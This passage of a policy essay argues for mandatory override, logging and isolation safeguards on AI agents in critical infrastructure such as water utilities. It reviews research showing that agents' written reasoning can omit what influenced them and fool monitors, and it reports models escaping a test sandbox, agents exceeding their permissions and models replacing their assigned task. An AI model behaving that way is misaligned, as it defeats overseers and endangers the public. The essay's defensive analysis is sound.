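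One explanation is that a model's written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to perform well. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence for this, along with cases where a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. This is a problem for utilities because many control decisions are simple enough for a capable model to make without written reasoning, so any reasoning it does write may not show how it made them.

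The range of decisions that AI agents can make without written reasoning is growing. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes, without written working. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about six minutes. A model that can do this much unwritten work could also choose a set point without leaving a useful explanation, although maths problems differ from dosing decisions.

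The most relevant experiment for agents concerns information that arrives through tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, asked 15 openly available models for their views on contested questions, such as a local vote on resettling refugees. They revealed the user's preferences either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, such as an email chain. They then measured how often the answer followed the preference while the reasoning did not record a decision to do so:

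unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records it)

If half the answers followed the preference and 40 per cent of those did not record it, the rate of unrecorded influence would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 per cent. On all 15 models, this rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the preference came through a tool, which is how a plant agent gets most of its information.

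Telling the models to attribute information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the model recorded the influence of user messages less often.

Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, try to detect influenced answers. Given one influenced and one uninfluenced answer, it would identify the influenced one about 72 per cent of the time. Adding the written reasoning to the inputs and answer improved that by at most two percentage points for user messages and had no detectable effect for tools. A weaker monitor gained slightly in both cases. The experiment dealt with opinions and relied on AI judges, so the exact figures may not hold for agents that control pumps, but it suggests that investigators lose less when a record omits the reasoning than when it omits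 the inputs.

A model's reasoning can look responsible even when the model has abandoned its assigned task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found models that replaced the task with a safety assessment of their own. A reader would need the original instruction to notice the substitution.

There is still a good case for keeping an agent's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) found that leading models had little control over what their reasoning contained, which makes deliberate concealment harder. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, calls reading this text an imperfect but valuable safeguard. If an agent writes that it is following an instruction in a contractor's report, investigators know where to look first. This advantage may not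 last, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

### What a law can require about reasons

A law can reasonably require utilities to keep any written reasoning their vendors make available, and to treat it as a lead to check against the other records. Some vendors show customers only a summary of the reasoning, and the log should label it as a summary. The law should not let a utility keep this text in place of a record of the agent's inputs, or treat a reassuring explanation as proof that the agent behaved properly.

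An audit logging rule should not require every agent to record reasons for its actions. The reinforcement-learning systems that run ENEOS Materials' distillation column and help dispatch power in Xinchang choose actions without writing reasons. A vendor could satisfy such a rule by adding an LLM that invents plausible explanations afterwards. CISA and its partners consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for operational technology. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions but excludes those made with infrastructure systems.

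A law can set stricter requirements for recording the reasons of the people in charge. A water utility can record why it let an agent change the chlorine dose, what limits it set and who accepted the risk. After an accident, a regulator can question the person who accepted the risk.

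## Isolation: what an agent can reach and change

An agent may ignore an instruction such as "never set the chlorine below 0.5 milligrams", so isolation puts the limit in equipment or software that the agent cannot alter.

### Four kinds of isolation

Network separation controls which computers an agent can send messages to. Limited permissions control what it may do on the computers it reaches. A sandbox, or contained computing environment, stops code that the agent runs from opening files or connections outside it. An independent protection system stops the chlorine pump when the dose is too high, using a device the agent cannot reach.

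| Measure | Example at the water utility | Harm it limits | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network separation | The agent has no route to other pumps' controllers | A hijacked agent attacking those controllers | Misuse of the connections that remain |
| Limited permissions | The agent's account can change one set point | Changes to other settings | A bad value for that set point |
| Contained environment | The agent's code runs on a machine that holds nothing else | Code spreading to other systems | Misuse of the tools the utility gave the agent |
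| Independent protection | A separate sensor and switch cut off the pump | An overdose, whatever caused it | Too little chlorine |

All four measures could work perfectly and still not prevent the agent's 2 a.m. mistake, when it cut the chlorine set point from 0.8 to 0.1 milligrams per litre. The agent used a connection, an account and a tool that the utility had given it, and the cut-off reacts only to too much chlorine. Preventing the mistake requires a limit on the set point.

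An agent's permissions also need checking every time it acts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer-support agent that relies on permissions granted at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, and the agent keeps using its old permissions to change accounts. Because the company has not separated its agents properly, the attacker then reaches the ones that handle billing and refunds. At a water utility, the equivalent could be write access someone granted for one weekend and forgot to remove.

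Containment is useful for testing an agent and for running code it has written. But OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026, so a utility should not make a sandbox its only barrier.

### Zones and one-way links

IEC 62443, a family of international standards for industrial cybersecurity, requires infrastructure operators to group equipment that needs the same degree of protection into zones. They must also identify every communication path between zones, called a conduit, and control what passes through it. The water utility might have one zone each for its business network, control room, pump controllers and chlorine cut-off. Safety equipment should have its own zone. If the utility cannot separate safety equipment from other equipment, it must treat everything in the shared zone as safety equipment.

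An agent that both reads email and writes set points connects email to the control system through a conduit missing from the network diagram. The utility could instead split the jobs between two programs and let only a number pass between them.

Firewalls control most conduits, but they usually allow replies, and a mistake in their settings can open a path into the plant. A one-way link, or data diode, has no return path to open. It typically has a light source on the plant's side and a light detector on the office side. The sender receives no confirmation that its data arrived, so it may number each message and send copies. The vendor's engineers also cannot log in through the link to fix a fault.

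American nuclear plants use one-way links extensively. Guidance for the NRC's 2009 cybersecurity rule describes five levels. Level 4 is the most protected, so the numbering runs opposite to the Purdue model's. Data may flow only outwards from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2. An agent on the office network of such a plant could analyse reactor temperatures but could not send a command back through the link.

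For AI in operational technology, CISA and its partners similarly prefer designs that push data out of the plant without giving the AI system lasting inbound access. An attacker who compromised a system with that access could use it as a permanent route into the plant. For data going to business networks, they recommend one-way transfers and a staging area that the operator can audit.

### Why protection systems stand apart

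An attacker who wants full control of an industrial process usually has to disable its protection system first, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Protect your Industrial Control Systems' Safety Instrumented Systems*. Hackers did this, or came close, in 2017. Fortune (2022) reports a US indictment over an attack with the Triton malware on a foreign refinery between May and September of that year. The refinery's work involved sulphur and carried a risk of explosion.

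The attackers entered through the office network, moved into the operational technology and from there reached the protection system, according to an FBI account in Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware 'will likely continue' threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector*. TechTarget's *US indicts Russian nationals for critical infrastructure attacks* reports that, according to the US Justice Department, the attackers had designed the malware to stop the safety systems from working. Instead, the intrusion triggered an emergency shutdown at the refinery. A quieter attack could have left staff relying on safety systems that no longer worked.

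Triton did not involve an AI agent, but an agent with access to the computer that programs both the ordinary controls and the protection system would be in a similar position to the attackers. The agent could remove the protection by mistake, or an attacker could hijack the agent to remove it.

IEC 61511, the safety standard for process industries such as refining and chemicals, normally calls for separate control and protection systems. According to the 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), separation makes a shared failure less likely, supports cybersecurity, and reduces the analysis needed to show that the protection works. It also lets engineers change the control system without disturbing the protection system, which they change far less often. This last reason is stronger for AI agents, since their vendors may replace the underlying model several times a year.

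The association, an industry group, describes four degrees of separation. In an air-gapped design, the two systems are not connected. In an interfaced design, a simple data link connects them. In an integrated design, they share a network and sometimes the workstation that engineers use to program them. In a "common" design, both run in the same controller. In 2017 integrated designs were becoming more popular, and the association warned that cyber risk rises with integration.

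A utility can use an agent with any of the first three designs if the agent cannot write to the protection system or use a shared engineering workstation. A common design makes this isolation much harder to show because it sends the agent's commands to the same controller that has to stop them.

Even with separate software, both systems can fail together if they depend on the same faulty sensor. HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, recommends reducing shared failures through physical separation and different kinds of technology, such as mechanical relief valves. The water utility could install a chlorine pump that delivers at most 3 kilograms an hour. At the utility's usual flow of 212 litres per second, no command from the agent could push the dose above about 4 milligrams per litre. If the flow halved, the dose could reach about 8 milligrams per litre, so the utility would still need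 the cut-off.

### What safety standards allow AI to do

IEC 61511 adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. Both grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). A function that acts only occasionally must fail less than once in 10 demands to meet SIL 1, and less than once in 10,000 to meet SIL 4.

The current edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, recommends against using AI above SIL 1, according to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) notes that mature safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. The guidance classifies AI by how well engineers can check it and by how it is used.

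*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) explains a scheme that classifies AI by technology and usage. Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing methods, class II only partly, and class III not at all. An LLM would presumably belong in class III. Usage levels run from A1, where AI makes automatic decisions within a safety system, to D, where it has no part in the safety function and cannot affect it.

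A third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. A draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* covers class I software, and class II if developers also follow a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, but not class III. Voting on the edition closed on 13 November 2026, but the IEC's entry for the standard (2026) still listed it as in development. The companion specification is also unfinished. ISO/IEC listed its volume of examples as a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026.

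The new edition will not by itself explain how to make AI safe, since the IEC's draft of the software volume (2025) only refers readers to outside guidance on AI. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British engineering institution, concludes that developers will need other kinds of safety argument because AI methods differ so much from those in conventional standards. CISA and its partners say that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

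For now, level D is the most realistic option for critical infrastructure. Flehmig and colleagues designed a system of this kind for ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, the AI estimates the leak rate and forecasts how the gas will spread, so that staff can act early. A conventional emergency shutdown still operates when the gas reaches a flammable concentration. A bad forecast might cause staff to act unnecessarily or too late, but it cannot block the shutdown. The researchers tested the forecasts on data from a rectangular channel, so they have not yet shown that the system works on a ship.

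### An agent in the vendor's cloud

An agent is hardest to isolate when it runs on a vendor's computers but has to change equipment at the plant. CISA and its partners suggest asking vendors whether their systems can run on site or without a constant internet connection. It is often practical to run a small predictive model this way, but many leading LLMs are available only through the cloud.

The water utility could choose among four designs. In the first, data leaves through a one-way link and the agent writes reports for managers, such as a forecast of next month's chlorine purchases. In the second, the agent also sends recommendations to a control-room screen that isn't connected to the controllers, and staff enter any change themselves. In the third, the agent proposes set points, and a fixed program at the plant, called the checker, accepts or rejects them. In the fourth, the agent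 has an account on the controller and writes set points directly.

| Design | What enters the plant's control network | Worst a hijacked agent could do to the dose | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data out only | Nothing from the agent | Mislead managers' plans | No help during a shift |
| Advice to staff | Values that staff type in | Persuade staff to enter a bad value | Staff time and overreliance |
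| Checked set points | One number at a time | Choose the worst sequence within the limits | The limits also block some good changes |
| Direct write access | Any command the account allows | Set any value the controller accepts | Safety depends on the agent |

The first design is the safest and is enough for many uses. The second keeps the network separate but depends on human judgement, which tends to weaken when the advice is usually good. Direct write access is the simplest to build. Limiting the account to one set point reduces the risk, but a single bad value can still cause harm.

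The third design needs a way to bring numbers in without giving the vendor lasting access. Once an hour, a computer at the plant could connect to a staging server, collect one proposed set point and disconnect. The vendor could not start a connection. The checker would accept only a pump number, a set point and a time, and discard anything else, including text. If no valid proposal arrived for a few hours, the fallback would take over.

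This arrangement is weaker than a one-way link because it still lets an outside agent influence the plant. CISA and its partners also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person involved. A utility should therefore use the third design without prior approval only where it could tolerate the worst sequence the checker would accept.

### A set-point checker with numbers

Suppose the checker accepts at most one change an hour. A new set point *s*(new) must satisfy two conditions, in milligrams per litre:

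0.5 ≤ *s*(new) ≤ 1.2

|*s*(new) − *s*(current)| ≤ 0.1

The agent's proposal to change the set point from 0.8 to 0.1 fails both checks, so the checker keeps it at 0.8 and alerts staff. The checker should not substitute the nearest permitted value, because a proposal that far out of range suggests that something is wrong with the agent.

Engineers can test this program completely, which nobody can do with an LLM. If set points run from 0 to 5 milligrams in steps of 0.01, there are 501 possible current values and 501 possible new ones, or 251,001 pairs. A computer can try them all in about a second. But the test shows only that the program applies its limits correctly, and the limits themselves may be wrong.

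Chlorine breaks down as water travels through the pipes. If the farthest homes are 24 hours away, the concentration that reaches them is roughly

*C* = *s* × e^(−24*k*)

where *k* is the rate of breakdown per hour. Suppose that *k* is 0.03 in ordinary water but 0.06 after a storm washes organic matter into the river, and that the utility wants at least 0.2 milligrams at the farthest homes. After a storm, a hijacked or mistaken agent could make these requests, starting from 0.8:

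| Time | Requested set point | Checker's response | Level at farthest homes, ordinary water | Level at farthest homes, after the storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 0.7 | Accepts | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 03:00 | 0.6 | Accepts | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 04:00 | 0.5 | Accepts | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 05:00 | 0.4 | Rejects | – | – |

Every accepted value would be safe in ordinary water. After the storm, the right response was to raise the set point to about 0.9, which would deliver 0.21 milligrams. Even an agent that did nothing would leave the farthest homes slightly short, at 0.19 milligrams. A checker that only reviews proposed changes cannot catch a failure to act.

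A permanent minimum of 0.9 would solve this problem but waste chlorine on most days. The utility could instead connect the checker to a sensor that measures the cloudiness of the incoming water, and the checker could raise the set point to 0.9 whenever the reading passes a threshold. The agent must not be able to alter the sensor's readings. If too little chlorine is the more likely danger, the checker could also let the agent raise the dose faster than it lowers it.

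Limits on separate settings can also miss a dangerous combination. Disinfection depends on the chlorine concentration multiplied by how long the water is in contact with it. Suppose the plant needs a product of at least 20 milligram-minutes per litre. A concentration of 0.5 milligrams per litre for 60 minutes gives 30, and 0.8 for 30 minutes gives 24, so both are safe. But 0.5 for 30 minutes gives only 15. If the agent controls both the dose and the flow, the checker has to calculate the product.

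Each extra rule makes the checker harder to test, and a process with hundreds of interacting settings may be too complicated to check this way. Engineers could then limit the agent to a few settings or let it only give advice. Where a checker is practical, they should assume that the agent is trying to cause damage and look for the most harmful sequence of changes the checker would accept, so that the plant's safety does not depend on guessing how a particular model will behave.

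### How isolation wears away

The most common practical objection to isolation is that connections gradually return. A manager wants live figures, a contractor wants to work from home, and each request seems reasonable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that remote monitoring helped infrastructure operators but also gave attackers new ways in. The worm at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant entered through a contractor's connection. CISA and its partners say that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need the internet to work, so a utility could add a new connection just by replacing an old controller.

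At least once a year, someone independent of the agent's vendor should inspect the isolation by looking for unrecorded modems, cables and wireless links, and by trying to reach the controllers from the business network. Any new connection should have a named owner and an expiry date. A physical one-way link helps because nobody can reverse it by changing a setting, although someone can still run a cable around it.

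Isolated systems also receive software updates late, leaving known flaws in place for months or years. Staff may bring in updates on portable drives, which can carry malware too. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, is widely believed to have reached an isolated Iranian uranium enrichment plant on a USB drive. The utility therefore needs a separate computer for checking updates and a test copy of its control system to try them on.

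Some delay in updating AI agents is useful. A cloud vendor can change a model overnight, and the new version may respond differently to the same maintenance report. A utility that decides when to switch can first run old data through the new model and compare its proposals with the previous version's. The checker and the protection system will need far fewer updates than the agent because they do much less.

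A harder objection to answer is that agents need outside information. A dosing agent works better with a weather forecast, and a grid agent may need electricity prices. Much of this information can enter as numbers in a fixed format. For example, the plant might accept 24 hourly temperatures from a named forecaster and reject any below −40 or above 50 degrees Celsius. A forecast in this format could not contain an instruction, though false numbers could still mislead the agent.

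Free text is more difficult because its flexibility is what makes an LLM useful. The utility could use one LLM, with no access to equipment, to read maintenance reports and fill in a form with fields such as "line 3 in service: yes or no". Staff would confirm any entry that affects the dose before the plant used it. A planted command in a report could still produce a false entry, but it would not reach the dosing agent as text. The form would leave out details that nobody thought to include, so in an unusual emergency staff would have to read the reports themselves.

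## Should the minimums be mandatory?

A water utility can install a disconnect switch, an audit log and a set-point checker without any law telling it to. The argument for compelling it has five premises:

1. An agent's failure could harm people who had no say in its use.
2. If the safeguards stay voluntary, serious gaps will remain.
3. Human override, audit logging and isolation reduce the harm.
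4. Regulators can specify the three safeguards and check them now.
5. The benefit exceeds the cost, including the cost of delaying useful automation.

The argument needs all five, and most opponents of a mandate reject only one or two.

### Harm to people with no say

Households do not choose their water utility's software, and most cannot switch suppliers. Pendleton and colleagues note that a faulty AI model at a bank might send someone an unneeded fraud alert, while one at a utility might cut off power and water. A company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing such failures, because most of the damage falls on other people.

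The columnist Rivera (2026), in *Why we shouldn't regulate AI into submission*, complains that debates about hypothetical dangers crowd out the practical question of what agents have permission to do. There is no well-documented public case of an AI agent causing serious physical harm through infrastructure. Customers have some say because most Americans get their water from public bodies that answer to voters, but they cannot tell from a water bill whether an agent can change set points.

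People and older controls also cause accidents, so an agent might make a plant safer overall. A rule that keeps good agents out therefore leaves plants less safe than they could be, as well as costing money, although this does not refute the premise.

### The grid before and after 2003

On 14 August 2003, a failure that began in Ohio cut off 61,800 megawatts of power to about 50 million people across Ontario and eight US states. The Government of Canada's *After the Blackout* (2015) puts the economic loss at $4 billion to $10 billion.

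Before the 2003 blackout, the power industry's own council wrote its reliability standards, and companies followed them voluntarily. FirstEnergy, the Ohio company where the blackout started, had let trees grow too close to its lines, and its staff did not notice for more than an hour that their control-room alarm software had stopped working. Investigators found the causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier blackouts (ACHR News, *Task force issues final report on 2003 blackout*, 2004). The industry had known what to fix, but some companies had not fixed it. *August 14th Blackout* (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) made mandatory standards with substantial penalties its first recommendation.

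Congress authorised mandatory reliability standards for the power grid in 2005, and the first 83 became binding in June 2007. The Canadian Electricity Association, an industry group, had supported mandatory standards for years, its president said in Electricity Forum's *CEA Says*. Companies on a shared grid have a strong reason to support them, because one company's overgrown trees can black out a neighbour that trims its own. Water utilities have less reason to hold each other to standards, since a chlorine failure in one town rarely affects the next.

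After power plants in Texas froze in February 2011, federal investigators recommended that owners protect them against the cold. The precaution stayed voluntary, and many owners did not take it. Plants froze again in February 2021, more than 4.5 million people lost power, and over 200 died. Federal regulators then made cold-weather protection mandatory. Binding standards did not end blackouts, however. About 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico lost power in September 2011, when such standards were already in force.

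### The chemical industry's voluntary code

The chemical industry offers a larger test, because researchers could compare companies that joined a voluntary scheme with companies that did not. The industry's US trade association started Responsible Care in October 1989, almost five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. King and Lenox describe the scheme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. About 180 member companies had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. One code, for example, required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much. Each company graded its own progress. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

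King and Lenox compared companies' toxic emissions up to 1996, adjusting for the size of each plant and the kind of chemicals it made. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in some models they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was not statistically significant in a stricter model that compared each company with itself over time, so the safer reading is that membership did not help. King and Lenox also warn that this is a single case.

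The whole industry nevertheless cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Companies can evidently improve without being required to, although federal law did require them to publish their emissions.

Two later studies by one pair of economists found that membership had a bad effect on pollution but a good one on accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to similar plants of non-members. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent, which implies a rate of about 4.3 without the scheme. A second statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants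 a year, or about 15 per cent of that rate.

The accident study is the best evidence against the premise that voluntary adoption leaves serious gaps. A plausible explanation for the split is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. Accidents can also hurt a company's competitors. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that this harm fell after the industry set up its scheme. The drop could reflect safer plants or better public relations.

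AI agents raise both kinds of problem. A utility has its own reasons to isolate an agent that could burn out its pumps. But an incomplete audit log does the utility no harm until after an accident, and then the missing entries may protect it in court. Voluntary adoption will therefore probably be weakest for logging.

### Pipelines before and after 2021

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees the security of US pipelines, issued voluntary guidelines in 2011 and revised them in 2018. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2019) contrasted these guidelines with the electricity standards, which regulators could enforce. TSA did not track which companies had adopted its guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), so nobody could say how large the gaps were.

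On 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline discovered ransomware in its business network. According to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Gordon, 2021), testimony from Congress's audit office, the company disconnected its pipeline controls as a precaution, although investigators had no sign that the attackers had reached them. That stopped 5,500 miles of pipeline for about a week, and petrol ran short across the southeastern United States.

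Kimberly Denbow of the American Gas Association defended the voluntary approach that month in BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. pipeline watchdog has 6 staff, no cybersecurity regulations*. "TSA Pipeline Security Guidelines act as a floor, whereas mandates provide a ceiling," she said, adding that any mandatory scheme is obsolete as soon as it is developed.

TSA abandoned that approach within weeks. In May it ordered critical pipeline companies to report incidents and compare their security with the guidelines. In July it ordered them to take protective measures, write a contingency plan and review their network design every year. Gordon noted that the old guidelines had left out key protective measures, so even a company that followed them fully would have had gaps.

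Denbow's warning was partly right, because TSA had to change its hurried orders. ITPro's *TSA amends cyber security requirements for pipeline operators* reports oil and gas groups' objection that the orders ignored differences in how pipelines operate. In July 2022, TSA rewrote the requirements as outcomes. According to TSA (2022), one of them is network separation good enough for operational technology to keep running safely when the office network is compromised. Colonial evidently could not rely on such separation in 2021.

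TSA has since issued more than 20 directives for pipelines and railways. It proposed a permanent rule in November 2024 but had not finished it by June 2026. How much safer the directives have made pipelines is hard to measure because shutdowns like Colonial's are so rare.

A major attack does not always lead to a mandate. Nearly two years after the Salt Typhoon hacks of American telephone companies became public, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill under which government and industry would write voluntary best practices (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*).

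There is less direct evidence about AI agents. In an April 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, which Rivera cites, 53 per cent of organisations said that agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and 47 per cent reported a security incident involving an agent in the previous year. The survey covers organisations in general, and there seems to be no equivalent for infrastructure operators. Its figures could be too low, since organisations without good logs may not notice violations, or too high, if organisations that had had trouble were more willing to respond.

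### Whether compelled safeguards work

Isolation can limit the damage whatever an agent does, override depends on staff having enough time and a working fallback, and logs mostly help prevent later accidents. Sharma and Pursiainen draw on recent ISO standards to argue that infrastructure should accept more AI autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time. Their argument supports requiring override, along with the isolation and records that make it useful.

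Their paper also contains a strong objection to relying on override. In a crisis, an AI system may face conditions outside its training, but people under stress take in less information and make more mistakes. Overwhelmed operators who take back control of a plant may therefore also make poor decisions. A rule for override needs to cover the fallback and operators' practice at taking over, which a legislature can easily leave out.

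Making a safeguard mandatory can also reduce it to paperwork. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program made outside certification compulsory for its members in 2005. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 chemical facilities and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. The certifiers reviewed how companies managed safety, and a company can more easily make its management look good than make a faulty switch work in front of an inspector. The study is therefore a stronger argument against a planning duty like Montana's than against a physical test.

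### The EPA's attempt to require checks

An inspector can already check some of an agent's safeguards without understanding its model, by pulling the disconnect and timing the response, asking for the log of a particular night, or sending the set-point checker a dangerous value. Sledjeski's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure*, a paper for the US research organisation MITRE, likewise starts from existing best practices to rank the protections Congress might require.

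Other duties are less ready to be made mandatory. CSET reported from a 2024 workshop that infrastructure companies were often unsure how to apply federal guidance on AI risk alongside cybersecurity guidance. One participant described responsibility for AI as a "hot potato" that senior managers passed around. It was also unclear what counts as an AI incident, so companies would at first be unsure when a legal duty to report one applied.

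Even a clear requirement needs someone to check compliance, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) failed to get such checks in place in 2023. States already carry out sanitary surveys, periodic inspections of each water system's source, treatment and equipment. On 3 March, the EPA said in a memorandum that existing rules required these surveys, or an equivalent state programme, to cover the cybersecurity of operational technology.

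Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memorandum in a federal appeals court on 17 April, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams. Two industry bodies, the American Water Works Association (AWWA) and the National Rural Water Association, joined them. The opponents made four main objections:

- The memorandum was really a new rule, and the EPA had skipped the public notice that a rule requires, as NACWA's *EPA withdraws drinking water cybersecurity memo* (2023) recounts.
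- Congress had limited cybersecurity duties to larger water systems, and the EPA had ignored that limit, according to Regulatory Oversight's *EPA withdraws cybersecurity rule for public water systems* (2023).
- Sanitary surveys "are not the right tool for the job", in the words of AWWA (2023).
- The checks would have significantly raised water prices in small towns, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Bird Glad Biden Administration Withdraws Water Rule* (2023).

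The court suspended the memorandum on 12 July but had made no final ruling on any of these points when the EPA withdrew it on 11 October. Fox (2023), in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*, blamed the litigation for the withdrawal, still said that good cybersecurity was essential to safe water, and encouraged states to carry out the checks voluntarily.

In late July 2026, attackers struck water utilities in at least seven states, degrading operations at some of them. Minnesota reported a coordinated attack on more than 30 community systems. Ampyx Cyber's *Water Cybersecurity Regulation* (2026) says that federal agencies described industrial controllers connected to the public internet, where whoever reached them first could change the password. Nobody has linked the attacks to AI agents. The 2023 checks might not have reached every utility by then, but any competent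 inspection of operational technology would include checking whether strangers can log in to the controllers.

The dispute provides little evidence about whether regulators can specify a disconnect or a log. A clear statute from Congress or a state legislature would remove the objections about procedure and authority, but not the objections about cost or about sanitary surveys, whose inspectors are trained to check wells and pumps and may not know how to test a network.

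### A break-even case

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the three safeguards cost $200,000 a year per site, and that one serious failure would cost the public $500 million. The rule pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of such a failure by at least

$200,000 ÷ $500,000,000 = 0.0004, or 0.04 percentage points.

Cutting the risk from 0.10 to 0.06 per cent a year would be enough. That would avoid one disaster every 2,500 years at a single site, or one every 2.5 years across 1,000 sites.

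This looks like an easy test to pass, but the answer depends heavily on the inputs.

| Illustrative case | Yearly cost per site | Loss from a serious failure | Yearly risk reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large site | $200,000 | $500 million | 0.04 percentage points |
| Large site, with useful automation delayed | $300,000 | $500 million | 0.06 points |
| Large site, at the average cost of TSA's proposed rule | $730,000 | $500 million | 0.15 points |
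| Small utility, full safeguards | $200,000 | $5 million | 4 points |
| Small utility, basic switch and log | $10,000 | $5 million | 0.2 points |

The second row assumes the rule causes a one-year delay in deploying an agent worth $1 million a year. Spread over ten years, the lost $1 million adds $100,000 a year to the cost. If the agent would also have prevented accidents, the delay costs more. American nuclear plants kept ageing analogue controls for years partly because digital replacements were hard to license.

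The third row comes from TSA's estimate that its pipeline and rail rule would cost $2.14 billion over ten years. Dividing that among 293 companies gives about $730,000 a year each. TSA's rule covers whole cybersecurity programmes, so it should cost more than three safeguards for one agent, but the figure is still a reason to be wary of optimistic estimates.

For the small utility, the full safeguards are not worth their cost unless its agent is extremely dangerous. The utility can avoid that cost by not using an agent. If the agent would have saved it $20,000 a year, the rule can cost it at most that much, though customers may also lose some safety. An expensive rule could therefore leave small utilities with no agents at all.

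Nobody yet knows whether a rule would achieve the reduction, because too few agents directly control infrastructure to estimate a failure rate, and vendors keep changing the models. Protection systems already prevent some of the failures, and some operators would install the safeguards without a mandate, so a mandate could reduce only the remaining risk. If the yearly risk from an agent at the large site is already below 0.04 per cent, even a perfect safeguard cannot pay for itself.

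Collecting enough data to show whether the rule works would take decades. If researchers followed 1,000 sites with the rule and 1,000 without it, they would expect about 0.6 failures a year in the first group and one in the second. Detecting that difference reliably, by the usual statistical standards, would take about 78 years. American nuclear regulators had the same difficulty with failed shutdowns and eventually relied on engineering judgement. TSA's *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024) includes a break-even analysis, which lets a regulator show how much a rule must achieve to justify its cost without predicting its actual effect.

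### How far aviation and nuclear power carry over

Aviation and nuclear regulators mostly approve equipment that stays the same for years. LLM vendors replace their models far more often. If each version needed approval, a vendor might retire a version before the regulator had finished reviewing it. Regulatory approval works better for the equipment around the agent. A disconnect switch or a set-point checker can stay the same when the model changes, provided engineers chose its limits without assuming the model would behave correctly.

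The number of utilities is a bigger problem. More than nine in ten of the roughly 50,000 US community water systems serve 10,000 people or fewer. If an inspector could visit 100 systems a year, visiting all 50,000 every three years would take about 167 inspectors. TSA's pipeline security branch had six staff when the Colonial Pipeline shut down. A rule limited to agents that can change physical equipment would cover far fewer sites at first, but some of the utilities it covered would still have nobody who understands the software.

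CSET recommends that larger utilities lend smaller ones staff and expertise. However, *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026) reports that CISA, a federal agency, is cutting back services that support critical infrastructure.

The analogy is even weaker for general-purpose suppliers. Boeing cannot sell an airliner without the FAA's approval, so it has to accept the FAA's terms. A leading AI company could lose every water utility in the country as a customer with little effect on its revenue. If the law required it to redesign its model for them, it might instead forbid utilities to use the model for control.

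The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, faced a similar problem when fewer manufacturers maintained special quality programmes for nuclear parts. It let plants use ordinary commercial parts after someone had verified that they were fit for safety use, a process called commercial-grade dedication. A water utility could likewise buy a general-purpose model and take responsibility for the safeguards around it. But engineers can test whether a relay opens at the right voltage, and they have no comparable test for an LLM. The utility could therefore use this method to verify the switch, the log and the checker, but not the model itself.

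The electricity standards may be a closer precedent than either industry. They bind companies of very different sizes, which buy much of their software from ordinary suppliers, and the regulator does not have to approve each product.

### The rival positions

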